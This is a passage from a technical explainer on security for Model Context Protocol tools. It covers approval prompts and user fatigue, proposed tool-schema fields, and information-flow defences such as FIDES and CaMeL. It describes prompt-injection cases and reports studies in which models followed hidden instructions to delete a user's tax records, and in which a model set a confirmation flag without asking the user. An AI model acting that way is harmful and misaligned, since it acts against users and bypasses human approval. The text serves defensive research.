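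Hosts have been slower to use the hints. In March 2026, the maintainers wrote that no client showed annotations in its approval prompts or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in use was a read-only mode in GitHub's server, which about 17% of the server's users had turned on. By October, Nuri found that Claude, ChatGPT, VS Code and Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, all used `readOnlyHint` to decide when to ask for approval. No client that Nuri checked acted on `idempotentHint` by default.

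Open-source software does worse. Yao and colleagues traced what happens by default in 41 open-source hosts and developer kits when a model calls an ordinary MCP tool. Of these, 32 don't ask the user for approval, including 16 of the 25 finished applications. A hint that the tool may be destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41. The developer kits leave approval to the application's developer, so finished products built with them may behave differently.

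Yao and colleagues also paired each of the 25 applications with each destructive tool in their sample, and found that 60.7% of the pairs had no enforced approval. They calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application followed the cautious defaults and asked for approval unless a tool was marked read-only or non-destructive. But users would also see many more needless prompts. Among tools that had looked destructive but turned out not to be, the share of pairs with a prompt would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

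### How often do people approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. Most of the requests were probably for safe, routine commands, so these rates don't prove carelessness. The same users rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for approval, so they do push back when a question seems worth their attention.

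Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid software testers. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making that classifier the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in a test environment, with none of their own projects at risk. Still, the drop during a session fits other evidence that repeated prompts wear people down. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports about agents and users' files. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. *Let the Agent Do It?*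 (2026), which examines how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit or fatigue instead of growing trust.

Fatigue doesn't fully explain why people approve actions they didn't request. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people who didn't work in software to supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Each prompt described the action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. Participants who decided on every action still approved 40.3% of the unrequested ones, and 35.3% of these participants let the agent read recent bank transactions.

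Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules, which left the decision to a later prompt. They saw fewer prompts than the first group, 10.9 on average instead of 18, yet approved 66.8% of the unrequested actions they were asked about. The groups aren't perfectly comparable, because each person's rules determined which prompts they saw. Some approvals may also have been sensible, since Yan counted a call to the airport to confirm a flight as unrequested, and many travelers would welcome one.

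### What should the user be approving?

A host could ask about the dentist's bill in either of these ways:

```
Allow "Send a payment"?
```

```
Pay Harbour Dental 40.00 euros?

Operator:  payment company at payments.example
Data sent: payee's name, amount
Effect:    40.00 euros will leave your account
```

The first prompt names only a function, using a title that the payment company wrote. For the second, the host can take the address from its own connection settings, look up who operates it, and copy the data from the model's call. The call's effect is harder to establish, because the host must rely on the tool's description or what its own developers know about the service.

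Most prompts in use resemble the first one. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), the typical prompt shows a raw command on a single line. Even a short command can hide what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code is in that file.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) measures how much improving approval prompts helps. In one scenario, a user wants to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Hidden instructions in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, and the agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, so the request looks harmless unless the user knows what is in the file.

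Eighty volunteers each judged six harmful and six legitimate requests. There were four kinds of prompt, with 20 people assigned to each:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
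| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

People approved fewer harmful requests when prompts gave more information, but they took about twice as long to decide. The improvement from the third prompt to the fourth may be due to chance. After statistical adjustment, the harmful approval rate was 7.9 percentage points lower with the fourth prompt, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the harmful requests. The study didn't test whether naming a server's operator helps.

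The history of web browsers gives some reason to doubt that labels would help much. A browser's padlock showed that the connection was encrypted, but fraudulent websites could have encrypted connections too. For some sites, browsers also displayed a company name that an outside authority had checked. Chrome and Firefox moved this name out of the address bar in 2019 because it did little to protect users. Chrome replaced the padlock in 2023 because many people thought it meant that a site was trustworthy.

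Labels in tool directories could cause the same confusion. Anthropic's directory marks servers as "Community" or "Verified". Reviewers test each tool of a Verified server, but the label indicates only quality, and the tools run the same way under either label.

A prompt should also make clear how much the user is approving. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) describes a user who chooses "Always Allow" for a file search tool while the agent is looking for prices in a sales folder. The agent can later search the user's entire home directory without asking again. The paper proposes offering choices such as allowing searches only in the sales folder. In a study with 16 people, participants granted these limited permissions 3.5 times as often as they granted permission for a whole tool under the ordinary prompts, and 15 preferred the new design. The study shows that people will use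 narrower permissions, but not that they notice more attacks.

### Can labels help the model?

A tool's annotations contain hints for the host, which doesn't have to pass them on to the model. In the dentist example, the tool list that the model reads contains none of these hints.

By 2024, researchers had tried two main ways to show a model which text to trust. A host can mark outside text, for example by placing it between special markers or altering it throughout to distinguish it from the user's instructions. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by source, so that it follows the user over a tool result. Both methods depend on the model to apply the distinction.

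Anthropic's coding agent uses a newer form of marking, in which a separate program scans each tool result before the model reads it. If the result looks like a prompt injection, the program adds a warning telling the model to treat the text as suspect and keep to what the user asked for. Anthropic hasn't published data on how well the warning works on its own.

Tests of the whole system suggest that current Claude models need the warning less than one might expect. The Trajectory Labs attacks all failed against three Claude models with the warnings and the classifier turned on, but Anthropic reports that even with these safeguards off, the average success rate against its latest models was 0.09%. If this average covers the same three models, with 720 attempts on each, that is about two successes. Most of the resistance therefore came from the models themselves. Safeguards outside the model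 made more difference for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack success rate against it fell from 19.03% to 5.83% when Codex automatically reviewed its actions.

Trajectory Labs had optimized these attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, so they don't show how the newer models would withstand an attacker who adapts to them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did look for weaknesses in Anthropic's classifier, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% across the attacks Apollo had shared and a new set it had withheld. Shaikh and Montaruli found that a model can recognize an attack and still carry it out, so even a correct warning doesn't guarantee a safe action.

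Labels that require the model's confirmation offer even less protection. Yao and colleagues built a test server that deleted a note only if the call included `confirm=true`. They hid an instruction in another tool's results telling the model to delete the user's tax records. Even when the instruction didn't mention `confirm=true`, models added it and deleted the records in 127 of 169 attempts.

Yao and colleagues tested only five low-cost models. One of them, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, never deleted the tax records. But when the user had asked it to delete a different note, it set `confirm=true` on its first call in 135 of 160 runs without checking with the user, so a confirmation that the model can fill in doesn't show that a person agreed.

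Anthropic removes untrusted text from its classifier's input instead of labeling it. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but no tool results, so hostile text in a result can't influence it directly. But like the host in the dentist example, the classifier can't determine where an argument such as the payee's name came from.

### Hints and contracts

The protocol's maintainers distinguish hints from contracts: "Hints inform decisions; contracts enforce them." If a label is useful only when it is true, they want something else to provide the guarantee, such as the authorization system or the software that runs the tool. A label like `title` can remain a hint because, at worst, the screen shows a misleading name.

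The Kubernetes server that Nuri helps develop can use its read-only hint to restrict which tools an agent can call. In Nuri's test setup, the server offered 23 tools. With its read-only setting on, it offered only the 15 marked as read-only, and the agent couldn't call the others. But one of those 15 returned the login details for the system. An agent that could also run commands on the computer could use them to make changes without the server. Nuri therefore recommends giving the server an account that lacks permission to make changes.

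Accurate hints can still spare users many needless prompts from servers they have good reason to trust. But unlike a hint, a spending limit at the payment company holds even if the label is wrong, the model follows a stranger's instructions and the user clicks "Allow" without reading.

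## What should a tool's interface state?

A spending limit at the payment company caps the damage from a bad payment, but it doesn't show who runs `send_payment` or stop the assistant from paying the same bill twice within the limit. A tool's interface can help with both problems if it contains the right fields.

### A redesigned payment tool

The payment company currently supplies little more than this:

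```json
{
  "name": "send_payment",
  "description": "Send money from the user's account to a payee",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee":  { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount"]
  }
}
```

The illustrative version below is not an existing standard. It combines features of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), ideas from open proposals, and some additions. The payment company, here called Example Pay, writes the `definition`. The host writes the `hostRecord` and keeps it on the user's laptop, so that a server can't fill in the results of its own identity check.

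```json
{
  "definition": {
    "name": "send_payment",
    "description": "Send money from the user's account to a payee",
    "inputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "payee":      { "type": "string" },
        "amount":     { "type": "string" },
        "paymentKey": { "type": "string" },
        "notAfter":   { "type": "string", "format": "date-time" }
      },
      "required": ["payee", "amount", "paymentKey", "notAfter"]
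    },
    "outputSchema": {
      "type": "object",
      "properties": {
        "outcome":   { "enum": ["not done", "done", "unknown"] },
        "paymentId": { "type": "string" },
        "payeeNote": { "type": "string" },
        "sources":   { "type": "object" }
      },
      "required": ["outcome", "sources"]
    },
    "_meta": {
      "com.example/dataGoesTo": ["Example Pay", "payee's bank", "fraud-checking company"],
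      "com.example/effect": "Money leaves the user's account",
      "com.example/undo": "Call cancel_payment within 30 minutes"
    }
  },
  "hostRecord": {
    "operator": {
      "name": "Example Pay",
      "address": "https://payments.example/mcp",
      "checkedBy": "The assistant's maker"
    },
    "scopedName": "examplepay.send_payment",
    "fingerprint": "sha256:4be1...",
    "permission": "Create payments of up to 100 euros"
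  }
}
```

The Model Context Protocol already lets servers add their own metadata under `_meta`. It reserves some key prefixes, so the company uses its own prefix.

| Field | Failure it addresses | Who vouches for it | Does MCP have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Operator's identity** | An impostor poses as a known company | Someone other than the server | No, but there is a proposal for signed documents |
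| **Scoped name** | A call goes to another server's tool with the same name | The host | Recommended, without a fixed format |
| **Fingerprint** | A definition changes after approval | The host | No, but SEP-1766 proposes one |
| **Permission** | A call uses more access than it needs | The service that granted the access | Partly: hosts hold credentials, but definitions don't list permissions |
| **Data recipients** | Data reaches companies the user doesn't know about | The operator | No, but trial software for SEP-1913 covers destinations |
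| **Effect and reversal** | The user approves something they can't undo | The operator | Partly: hints describe the effect, but not how to reverse it |
| **Deadline** | A payment goes through after the assistant has given up | The host sets it and the operator enforces it | No |
| **Idempotency key** | The user pays twice | The host creates it and the operator enforces it | No, the maintainers postponed it |
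| **Outcome** | An error doesn't show whether money moved | The operator, or the host if no reply arrives | Partly: an error flag and optional output schemas |
| **Sources** | A stranger's text looks like the operator's | The operator, within limits set by the host | No, but SEP-1913 proposes it |

The formal route for changing the Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a Specification Enhancement Proposal (SEP). MCP's index of accepted and final SEPs has entries up to October 2026, but SEP-1766, SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 are not among them.

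### Who vouches for the operator?

A web server's security certificate shows that the host has reached `payments.example`, but not whether the company there deserves trust. Metere (2026), in *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, proposes a signed document that says which servers a host may use and how sensitive their data may be. Each server publishes its document at a fixed web address, and the host checks it before calling any tool:

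1. The host finds the signer's key in its own list of trusted signers. It rejects the server if the key is missing or has expired, or if the signer may not vouch for the sensitivity level in the document.
2. It checks the signature, which would no longer match if anyone had altered the document.
3. It compares the document's sensitivity level with the level that the call requires. Each organization can use its own scale, so a hospital might rank patient records above internal memos.
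4. If the document lists web hosts, the host checks that the server is at one of them.

The assistant's host also keeps a list of permitted tools for each server and refuses all others, so accepting Example Pay would not give the model access to every tool the company adds later.

A valid document proves that a signer the host trusts has vouched for this server at this level, but an admitted server can still misuse the data it receives or change a permitted tool's definition. The level applies to the whole server, not to each tool, and a document can't yet be revoked early. The list of web hosts is optional, and if Example Pay left it out, another server could present a copy of Example Pay's document as its own.

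Metere had a language model generate 27,025 different tool names that weren't on the permitted list and 14,378 forged documents. The software rejected all of them. This is weak evidence, because the software accepts only exact names and the model had no signing key. The tests were more useful for exposing a flaw in an earlier version, which didn't check whether a document belonged to the site presenting it.

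Metere built the system so that an agent could use Google's Gmail server, but Google doesn't publish such a document. The agent relies instead on a locally signed file and a local list of permitted Gmail tools, and the list provides the protection. According to the paper, Metere has not yet submitted the specification to MCP's maintainers, but the acknowledgements mention a companion proposal, SEP-2809. The official index doesn't list SEP-2809 as accepted or final.

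### A fingerprint of what the user approved

A fingerprint is a short value computed from the whole tool definition. The host first puts the definition into a standard form, so that field order doesn't matter, and then applies a *hash function* such as SHA-256. Even a one-word change produces a different value. The host stores the fingerprint when the user approves the tool, and requests approval again if a later definition has a different fingerprint.

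A tool's fingerprint has to cover its entire definition. *hardened-mcp-server*, a small personal project by jkelly-dev1, found that a fingerprint of only the text in the approval dialog caught one of eight changes. A server could leave the visible title alone and put new instructions in an argument's description.

SEP-1766 proposes that servers publish a SHA-256 fingerprint for every tool. The proposal was still open on 1 May, according to MCP Hangar's *ADR-004* (2026), written by the developers of software that intercepts MCP traffic. A published fingerprint helps people refer to a particular version of a tool, but a dishonest server can change the definition and publish a new fingerprint to match. To detect this, the host must check the definition against a fingerprint it stored itself.

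A signature can also prove who wrote the definition. *SPEC Tool Signing v1* describes a format that contains a fingerprint of the definition, the signer's key and a signature. The signature would expose a change by someone who lacks the key, but not a harmful change by the author. Neither a signature nor a fingerprint covers the code behind the tool.

### Which permission does the call use?

The `permission` field shows the access that the host will use, such as creating payments of up to 100 euros. The host should get this value from the service that granted the access. Under the Model Context Protocol, a server can already limit the tools it returns to those the user's permissions allow, but a tool's definition has no standard field for the permission it needs.

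The July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol made it harder for credentials to reach the wrong service. A host may connect to many servers, each with its own sign-in service (an *authorization server*), and it identifies itself to each service with an ID and sometimes a secret. The host must now store these credentials under the identifier of the service that issued them and never use them with another service. If a server switches to a different sign-in service, the host must register again.

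The revision also addresses attacks in which a malicious service gets a host to hand over a sign-in code issued by another service. When the user signs in, the sign-in service should include its identifier in the reply, in a field called `iss`. If the field is present, the host must compare it with the issuer it expected before exchanging the code for access. The field isn't required, so some hosts will have nothing to compare.

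These rules establish which service issued a credential, but not whether Example Pay is honest or needs all the access it requests. They also don't help with a local program that has no sign-in, such as `search_notes`.

### Asking about a call before making it

One tool can do both harmless and harmful things. *SEP-1862*, a proposal by Sam Morrow of GitHub (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), gives the example of a tool called `manage_files`, which can read or delete files. The tool's annotations have to describe the worst case, so a host may request approval even for a read. The proposal adds a `tools/resolve` request, in which the host sends the tool's name and intended arguments, and the server returns a definition with annotations for that call.

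The current proposal leaves out permissions but allows for adding them to the same exchange later. Morrow would like GitHub's server to read public repositories without requesting access to private ones. But the same tool reads both, so the server has to request the broader access from everyone.

A reviewer liked the idea but asked what a host should do if the returned definition had a new argument schema that made the intended arguments invalid. Private data in the arguments may also leave the laptop before the user has approved anything, because the host sends the arguments to the server to find out whether it should ask the user. For `send_payment`, which always moves money, the extra request would add little.

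The proposal gained a sponsor and became a draft in February 2026. In April, the Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* still listed it as a draft. The group behind the charter can recommend changes but can't adopt them.

### Labels for data as well as tools

MCP's existing annotations describe tools. SEP-1913, a proposal from GitHub and OpenAI, would also label the data that tools return. gyorgy's *MCP annotations are a UX layer, not a security layer* lists the main fields: `sensitiveHint` rates sensitivity from low to high, `privateHint` marks private data, `maliciousActivityHint` warns of a possible attack, and `attribution` records where data came from. The labels would stay with the data as the agent works, and each item in a list of search results could be labeled separately.

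A host could then refuse to send private data to tools that deal with outside parties. But that rule would also block the dentist's payment, because the amount comes from a private note and Example Pay is an outside company. The host needs a way to send the payee and the amount while keeping the rest of the note on the laptop.

Only the server can supply some of this information. GitHub's server knows whether a repository's owner or a stranger wrote an issue, while the host receives just the text. In the redesigned tool, a result could look like this:

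```json
{
  "outcome": "done",
  "paymentId": "pay_x7k2",
  "payeeNote": "Thank you for your visit",
  "sources": {
    "outcome": "Example Pay",
    "paymentId": "Example Pay",
    "payeeNote": "Harbour Dental"
  }
}
```

The host can now treat `payeeNote` as text from the dental practice, even though Example Pay delivered it. The host should let these labels lower its trust in a piece of text but never raise it. If Example Pay labeled a note as written by the user, the host should ignore the label.

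Labels that show where text came from need support outside the server. Krakauer and Schaad report that developers of a file transfer server tried to wrap outside text in markers showing its origin, but this failed because nothing in MCP carried or recognized the markers. MCP lets servers state who a piece of content is for, how important it is and when it last changed, but not who wrote it.

SEP-1913 was also a draft in April 2026. Its supporters have started writing trial software. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 describes labels for where a tool's inputs and outputs go and how severe its effects are. These labels closely resemble the redesign's `dataGoesTo` and `effect` fields.

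### A deadline makes "unknown" temporary

MCP's `isError` flag doesn't show whether a payment took place. "The bank did not respond" counts as an error, but the bank may still have moved the money. The redesigned tool instead has three outcomes, including "unknown", which the host records itself if no reply arrives.

An idempotency key prevents a second payment when the host repeats a call. If the first request never arrived, however, the repeat will make the payment, which may no longer be what the user wants. They might have paid at the dentist's desk in the meantime. A deadline solves this if Example Pay's server runs these checks in order, as one transaction:

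```
send_payment(payee, amount, paymentKey, notAfter):
    if notAfter was more than 30 days ago: return "unknown"
    if paymentKey has a stored outcome:    return it
    if notAfter has passed:                store and return "not done"
    make the payment, store the outcome and return it
```

Suppose the assistant sends the payment at 10:30 with a deadline of 10:31, and the connection drops. At 10:32 the host resends the identical call to find out what happened. This can't trigger a new payment because the deadline has passed. If the payment went through, the server returns the stored "done". If the first request never arrived, the server stores and returns "not done", and it will refuse the first request if it turns up later.

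Example Pay keeps each record until 30 days after its deadline. Without the first check, the server would return "not done" for a payment whose record it had deleted. The design also assumes that the laptop's and server's clocks roughly agree. If a separate bank makes the transfer, the server may have to store "unknown" and update it when the bank replies.

The host should create the key and the deadline before the first attempt and leave both out of the schema it shows the model. It can then repeat the call itself until it gets an answer, so the model never sees a timeout and writes a second payment in response. If the server stays unreachable, the host can report "unknown" and hold back further payments to Harbour Dental until the user decides.

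Example Pay could add both arguments today, but other companies may choose different names and rules. The March 2026 proposal for a standard `idempotencyKey` came out of discussions in MCP's financial services group. A maintainer closed it, explaining that the official software couldn't add fields ahead of the specification. MarlzRana's discussion with the maintainer shows that the project had postponed idempotency keys to a separate SEP, which nobody had yet filed. The index of accepted and final SEPs lists none on idempotency keys.

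### What the NSA recommends

The US National Security Agency's guidance *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (May 2026) supports including several of these fields. It warns that a server can often gain new abilities after the user approves it without needing approval again, that tools with similar names can be confused, and that MCP has no way to exchange role-based permissions when a connection starts. The guidance predates the protocol's July revision, so its criticism of sessions no longer applies.

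The NSA writes that idempotency is "not directly enforced by MCP" and that the protocol leaves it to JSON-RPC and message queues. It adds that in practice the responsibility falls on the client side, where developers may overlook it. But a client can't prevent duplicates alone, because the server has to recognize a repeated request. Munjal likewise writes that idempotency exists only if the server enforces it.

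The guidance also recommends signing sensitive messages inside the JSON. MCP relies on encrypted connections, which protect a message only between the two ends of each connection. A company's gateway may decrypt the message, inspect it and send it on over a new connection. A signature in the message would let the recipient detect whether the gateway had changed the amount. The NSA also recommends that messages include an expiry time and information that lets the recipient detect copies. An individual draft, not adopted by the IETF, proposes signatures for MCP messages and tool definitions, and protection against copied messages.

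A payment server needs one identifier for each message and another, the idempotency key, for each intended payment. If an attacker records a signed payment and sends it again, the server should recognize the message identifier and reject the copy. But when the host retries after a lost reply, it signs a new message with a new expiry time, which the server would treat as a new payment without an idempotency key.

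A signed reply can still be false, but it would give the user evidence that Example Pay had sent it.

The NSA prefers local servers for private data because they reduce the risk of leaks. This advice depends on the agency's other recommendation, to restrict what each server can reach.

### Who can fix which risk?

The nonprofit OWASP publishes lists of software security risks, including a top ten for MCP. Krakauer and Schaad assigned each of the ten to the place where it is best addressed: the server, a *gateway* that applies an organization's rules to traffic between hosts and servers, or the protocol. They also rated how reliable the available protection is.

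| Risk | Where to address it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed tokens and secrets | Server | High |
| Permissions that grow too broad | Server | High |
| Weak authentication and authorization | Server | High |
| Tampered software packages | Server | Medium |
| Command injection | Server | Medium |
| Missing logs and monitoring | Gateway | Medium |
| Unapproved servers | Gateway | Medium |
| Tool poisoning | Protocol | Low |
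| Text that changes what the agent is trying to do | Protocol | Low |
| Too much data shared through the context | Protocol | Low |

Confidence in a protection is high if developers can test it and attackers can't get around it without finding a bug. Confidence is medium if the protection works inside the server but can't stop threats that start elsewhere, and low if different wording or the model's unpredictable behavior can defeat it.

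Careful server developers can therefore deal with half the list, but not with hostile text in another server's tool. At the file transfer company, the controls rated high worked as expected. The developers dropped a plan to mask sensitive fields because it made the software less useful.

The evidence comes from one server, which one of the researchers helped develop. The researchers didn't measure how often attacks succeeded. They expect anyone who applies their questions to reach the same ratings, but they didn't test this with other analysts.

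The mapping also leaves out the host, where much of the redesigned interface belongs, because Krakauer and Schaad wrote it for server developers. A host that stores fingerprints can detect when a server changes a tool's description after approval, without any change to MCP. Part of the risk of tool poisoning remains, because a description may be malicious from the start.

### The cost of more fields

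Ten fields would be much more work for server authors, who already fill in MCP's four hints unevenly. But the host supplies the scoped name, the fingerprint and the permission, and an operator needs to prove its identity only once for all its tools. A weather forecast needs no idempotency key or reversal instructions. If the full set were required only for tools that change something, most of the work would fall on services like Example Pay, where a mistake costs money.

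Longer definitions also take up space in the context. If the extra fields took 100 tokens per tool, 100 tools would use another 10,000. Krakauer and Schaad warn that tool definitions and results can exhaust a model's context, and that no single server can control the total. The model doesn't need most of the fields, so the host could show it only this:

```json
{
  "name": "examplepay.send_payment",
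  "description": "Operator: Example Pay (checked). Effect: money leaves the user's account. Operator's description: Send money from the user's account to a payee",
  "input_schema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "payee":  { "type": "string" },
      "amount": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["payee", "amount"]
  }
}
```

False declarations are harder to deal with. gyorgy argues that SEP-1862 and SEP-1913 help honest servers describe themselves but "do not make dishonest servers detectable." That is true of `dataGoesTo`, which nobody outside Example Pay can check. Other fields are easier to check. A reviewer can send the same key twice to a test account and see whether the money moves only once, and the host can compute a fingerprint without the server's help.

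Some hosts may ignore the new fields. In a March 2026 post, the Model Context Protocol's maintainers wrote that developers of autonomous agents see confirmation prompts as a nuisance and prefer sandboxes, while large companies want more annotations. The maintainers suggested trying out new metadata under `_meta` first, but acknowledged that ordinary clients won't act on keys they don't recognize. They also asked what a client would do differently because of each new annotation.

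By that test, the deadline and the idempotency key are the strongest additions. They are required arguments, so the server can reject a payment without them. But a host that isn't built to handle them would leave the model to make up the key, which weakens the protection against duplicates. A warning under `_meta` that a payment can't be reversed after 30 minutes has no effect unless the host displays it or acts on it.

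## How can the boundary be enforced outside the model?

The host delivers every call the model writes, so the host's code can refuse a payment even when hostile text has caused the model to request it. *Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025) describes the host as the point where a Model Context Protocol (MCP) application enforces its policies. According to the research it surveys, a person's approval is the main defense there and often the only one.

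Persuasive text cannot make ordinary code ignore a rule, but the code needs information about the data to apply the rule. *Information-flow control* provides it through *provenance labels*. The host labels each piece of data with its source and how far the host trusts it, then applies rules to these labels to determine where the data may go and which actions it may influence.

### Two labels on every value

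Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, attach two labels to each value that an agent handles:

- The *integrity* label is "trusted" or "untrusted". A value is untrusted if an attacker could have written or influenced it.
- The *confidentiality* label lists who may read the value.

When an agent derives a new value from two older ones, the host combines their labels. The result is trusted only if both sources are trusted, and only people who may read both sources may read the result. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Carla another, only Ben may read a summary of the two. With *i* for integrity and *R* for the set of readers, the rule is:

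```
(i1, R1) combined with (i2, R2)  =  (i, R1 ∩ R2)

    where i = trusted    if i1 and i2 are both trusted
          i = untrusted  otherwise
```

The host gives everything the model writes the combined label of the model's whole context, because nobody can tell which words in that context led it to write a particular amount. The combined label is at least as strict as each label that went into it.

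Before each call, the host compares the labels with the rule for that tool. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, use two rules, which look roughly like this:

```
may_act(call):                 # tools that change something
    the context that produced the call is trusted
    and each argument that has to be trusted is trusted

may_send(call, recipients):    # tools that send data out
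    may_act(call)
    or every recipient may read the data
```

The "or" lets a user disclose private data on purpose. If only trusted text led to the call, the host treats the disclosure as the user's choice.

### The dentist's bill with labels

The assistant's context might contain these texts:

| Text in the context | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Trusted | Anyone |
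| The user's own notes and calendar entries | Trusted | The user |
| A stranger's calendar invitation | Untrusted | The user and the stranger |
| **The first two combined** | Trusted | The user |
| **All three combined** | Untrusted | The user |

Suppose first that the user wrote both the calendar entry and the note with the amount. The context stays trusted, so the host allows the payment. A blanket ban on sending private data to outside companies would have blocked it.

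Now suppose a stranger has sent an invitation for Tuesday that mentions the dentist and gives the amount due as 400 euros. Once the model reads the invitation, the context is untrusted. The model writes a call to `send_payment` for 400.00, and the host refuses it or asks the user. The host can also report that the context includes text from a stranger.

The same labels stop an invitation from leaking private appointments through `fetch_page`. The context is untrusted and the website's owner isn't among the permitted readers, so the call fails both parts of the rule.

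The host would flag the payment even if the invitation came from the real practice and gave the right amount, because the label shows only who could have influenced the amount. It would also flag a payment whose amount came from the user's own note if the model had already read the invitation, so a single untrusted sentence can restrict the rest of the task.

### FIDES hides untrusted text in variables

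A host can avoid this by keeping untrusted text out of the main model's context. Willison proposed a pattern for doing so, in which a privileged model with tools directs a quarantined model without tools. The quarantined model reads the untrusted text, and the privileged model sees only placeholders for the results, such as `$VAR1`.

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built this pattern into a system called FIDES. It could process the dentist's bill like this:

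1. The planning model reads the user's request and calls `read_calendar`.
2. The host compares the label of each returned field with that of the context. It shows the model the user's own entries, but stores the stranger's text in a variable and shows only a name such as `#read_calendar_0.description`. The context stays trusted.
3. If the planning model needs a fact from the hidden text, it sends a question to the quarantined model. The host stores the answer in a new variable with the combined labels.
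4. The planning model can use a variable as an argument. The host inserts the content and checks its labels before it makes the call.
5. The planning model can also ask to see the hidden text. This makes the context untrusted and limits later calls.

If the labels and rules are right, the host blocks every forbidden call, even one prompted by a hidden instruction. The formal guarantee covers direct flows of secret data, but an observer might still learn something from which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) criticizes this gap and develops a guarantee that also covers such indirect leaks.

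The rules also have to cover the right arguments. When an agent sends a message, the host might require a trusted recipient but allow an untrusted body, such as a summary of a web page. For a payment, both the recipient and the amount must be trusted. Costa and colleagues note that the rules in their experiments did not check arguments. Under such rules, a stranger couldn't make the agent start a payment, but could still influence the amount of one the user had requested.

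### CaMeL writes the whole plan first

CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Google DeepMind and others presented in 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it works. The privileged model sees the user's request but no tool results, and writes a program in a restricted form of Python. For the dentist's bill, the program might be:

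```python
events = read_calendar(date="2026-12-08")
payee  = ask_quarantined("Which dental practice is this appointment with?", events)
notes  = search_notes(query="dentist")
amount = ask_quarantined("How much does the user owe?", notes)
send_payment(payee=payee, amount=amount)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. The quarantined model extracts the payee and the amount but can't call tools. The interpreter records each variable's sources and who may read it. CaMeL calls these records capabilities, although they work like labels rather than the unforgeable references that Hardy described. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the arguments and their records, then allows or denies the call.

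Text in an invitation can't add a call to this program, but it can change a value or, if the planning model wrote branches, affect which one runs. If the quarantined model reads a false practice name in the invitation, `payee` will contain that name. Whether the payment goes through then depends on the policy, which can deny the call because `payee` comes partly from a stranger.

The planning model in FIDES can look at a result and change its plan, but doing so restricts its context. CaMeL's planning model has to anticipate every step.

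Neither design protects against a poisoned tool definition, because both treat definitions as trusted and let the planning model read them. The host could label definitions from unknown developers as untrusted, but then the context would be untrusted from the start and the host would have to treat every payment as suspect. Such definitions need a separate safeguard, such as having the host's own developers write or check the descriptions.

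### How many tasks do agents still complete?

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and chat applications. Its attacks hide instructions in the data that tools return. Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The completion rates below are averages of their results without attacks across the four applications.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
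|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 152 | 84% |
| FIDES with its checks turned off | 21 | 61% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES with labels and checks | 0 | 50% |

Labels and checks stopped every attack in both agents. With these protections, FIDES completed more tasks than the ordinary agent (16% more with the reasoning model o1), but far fewer than an agent with no protection. In banking, the completion rate fell from 98.8% to 52.5% because many of those tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it.

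The zeros partly reflect how the researchers assigned the labels. They marked a data field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, so no attack could come from a field with the wrong label. In real use, someone has to decide which fields to distrust without a list of the attacks.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites a completion rate of 77% for CaMeL on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. None of the attacks that CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. These figures don't show that CaMeL is better than FIDES, because the tests used different models and policies.

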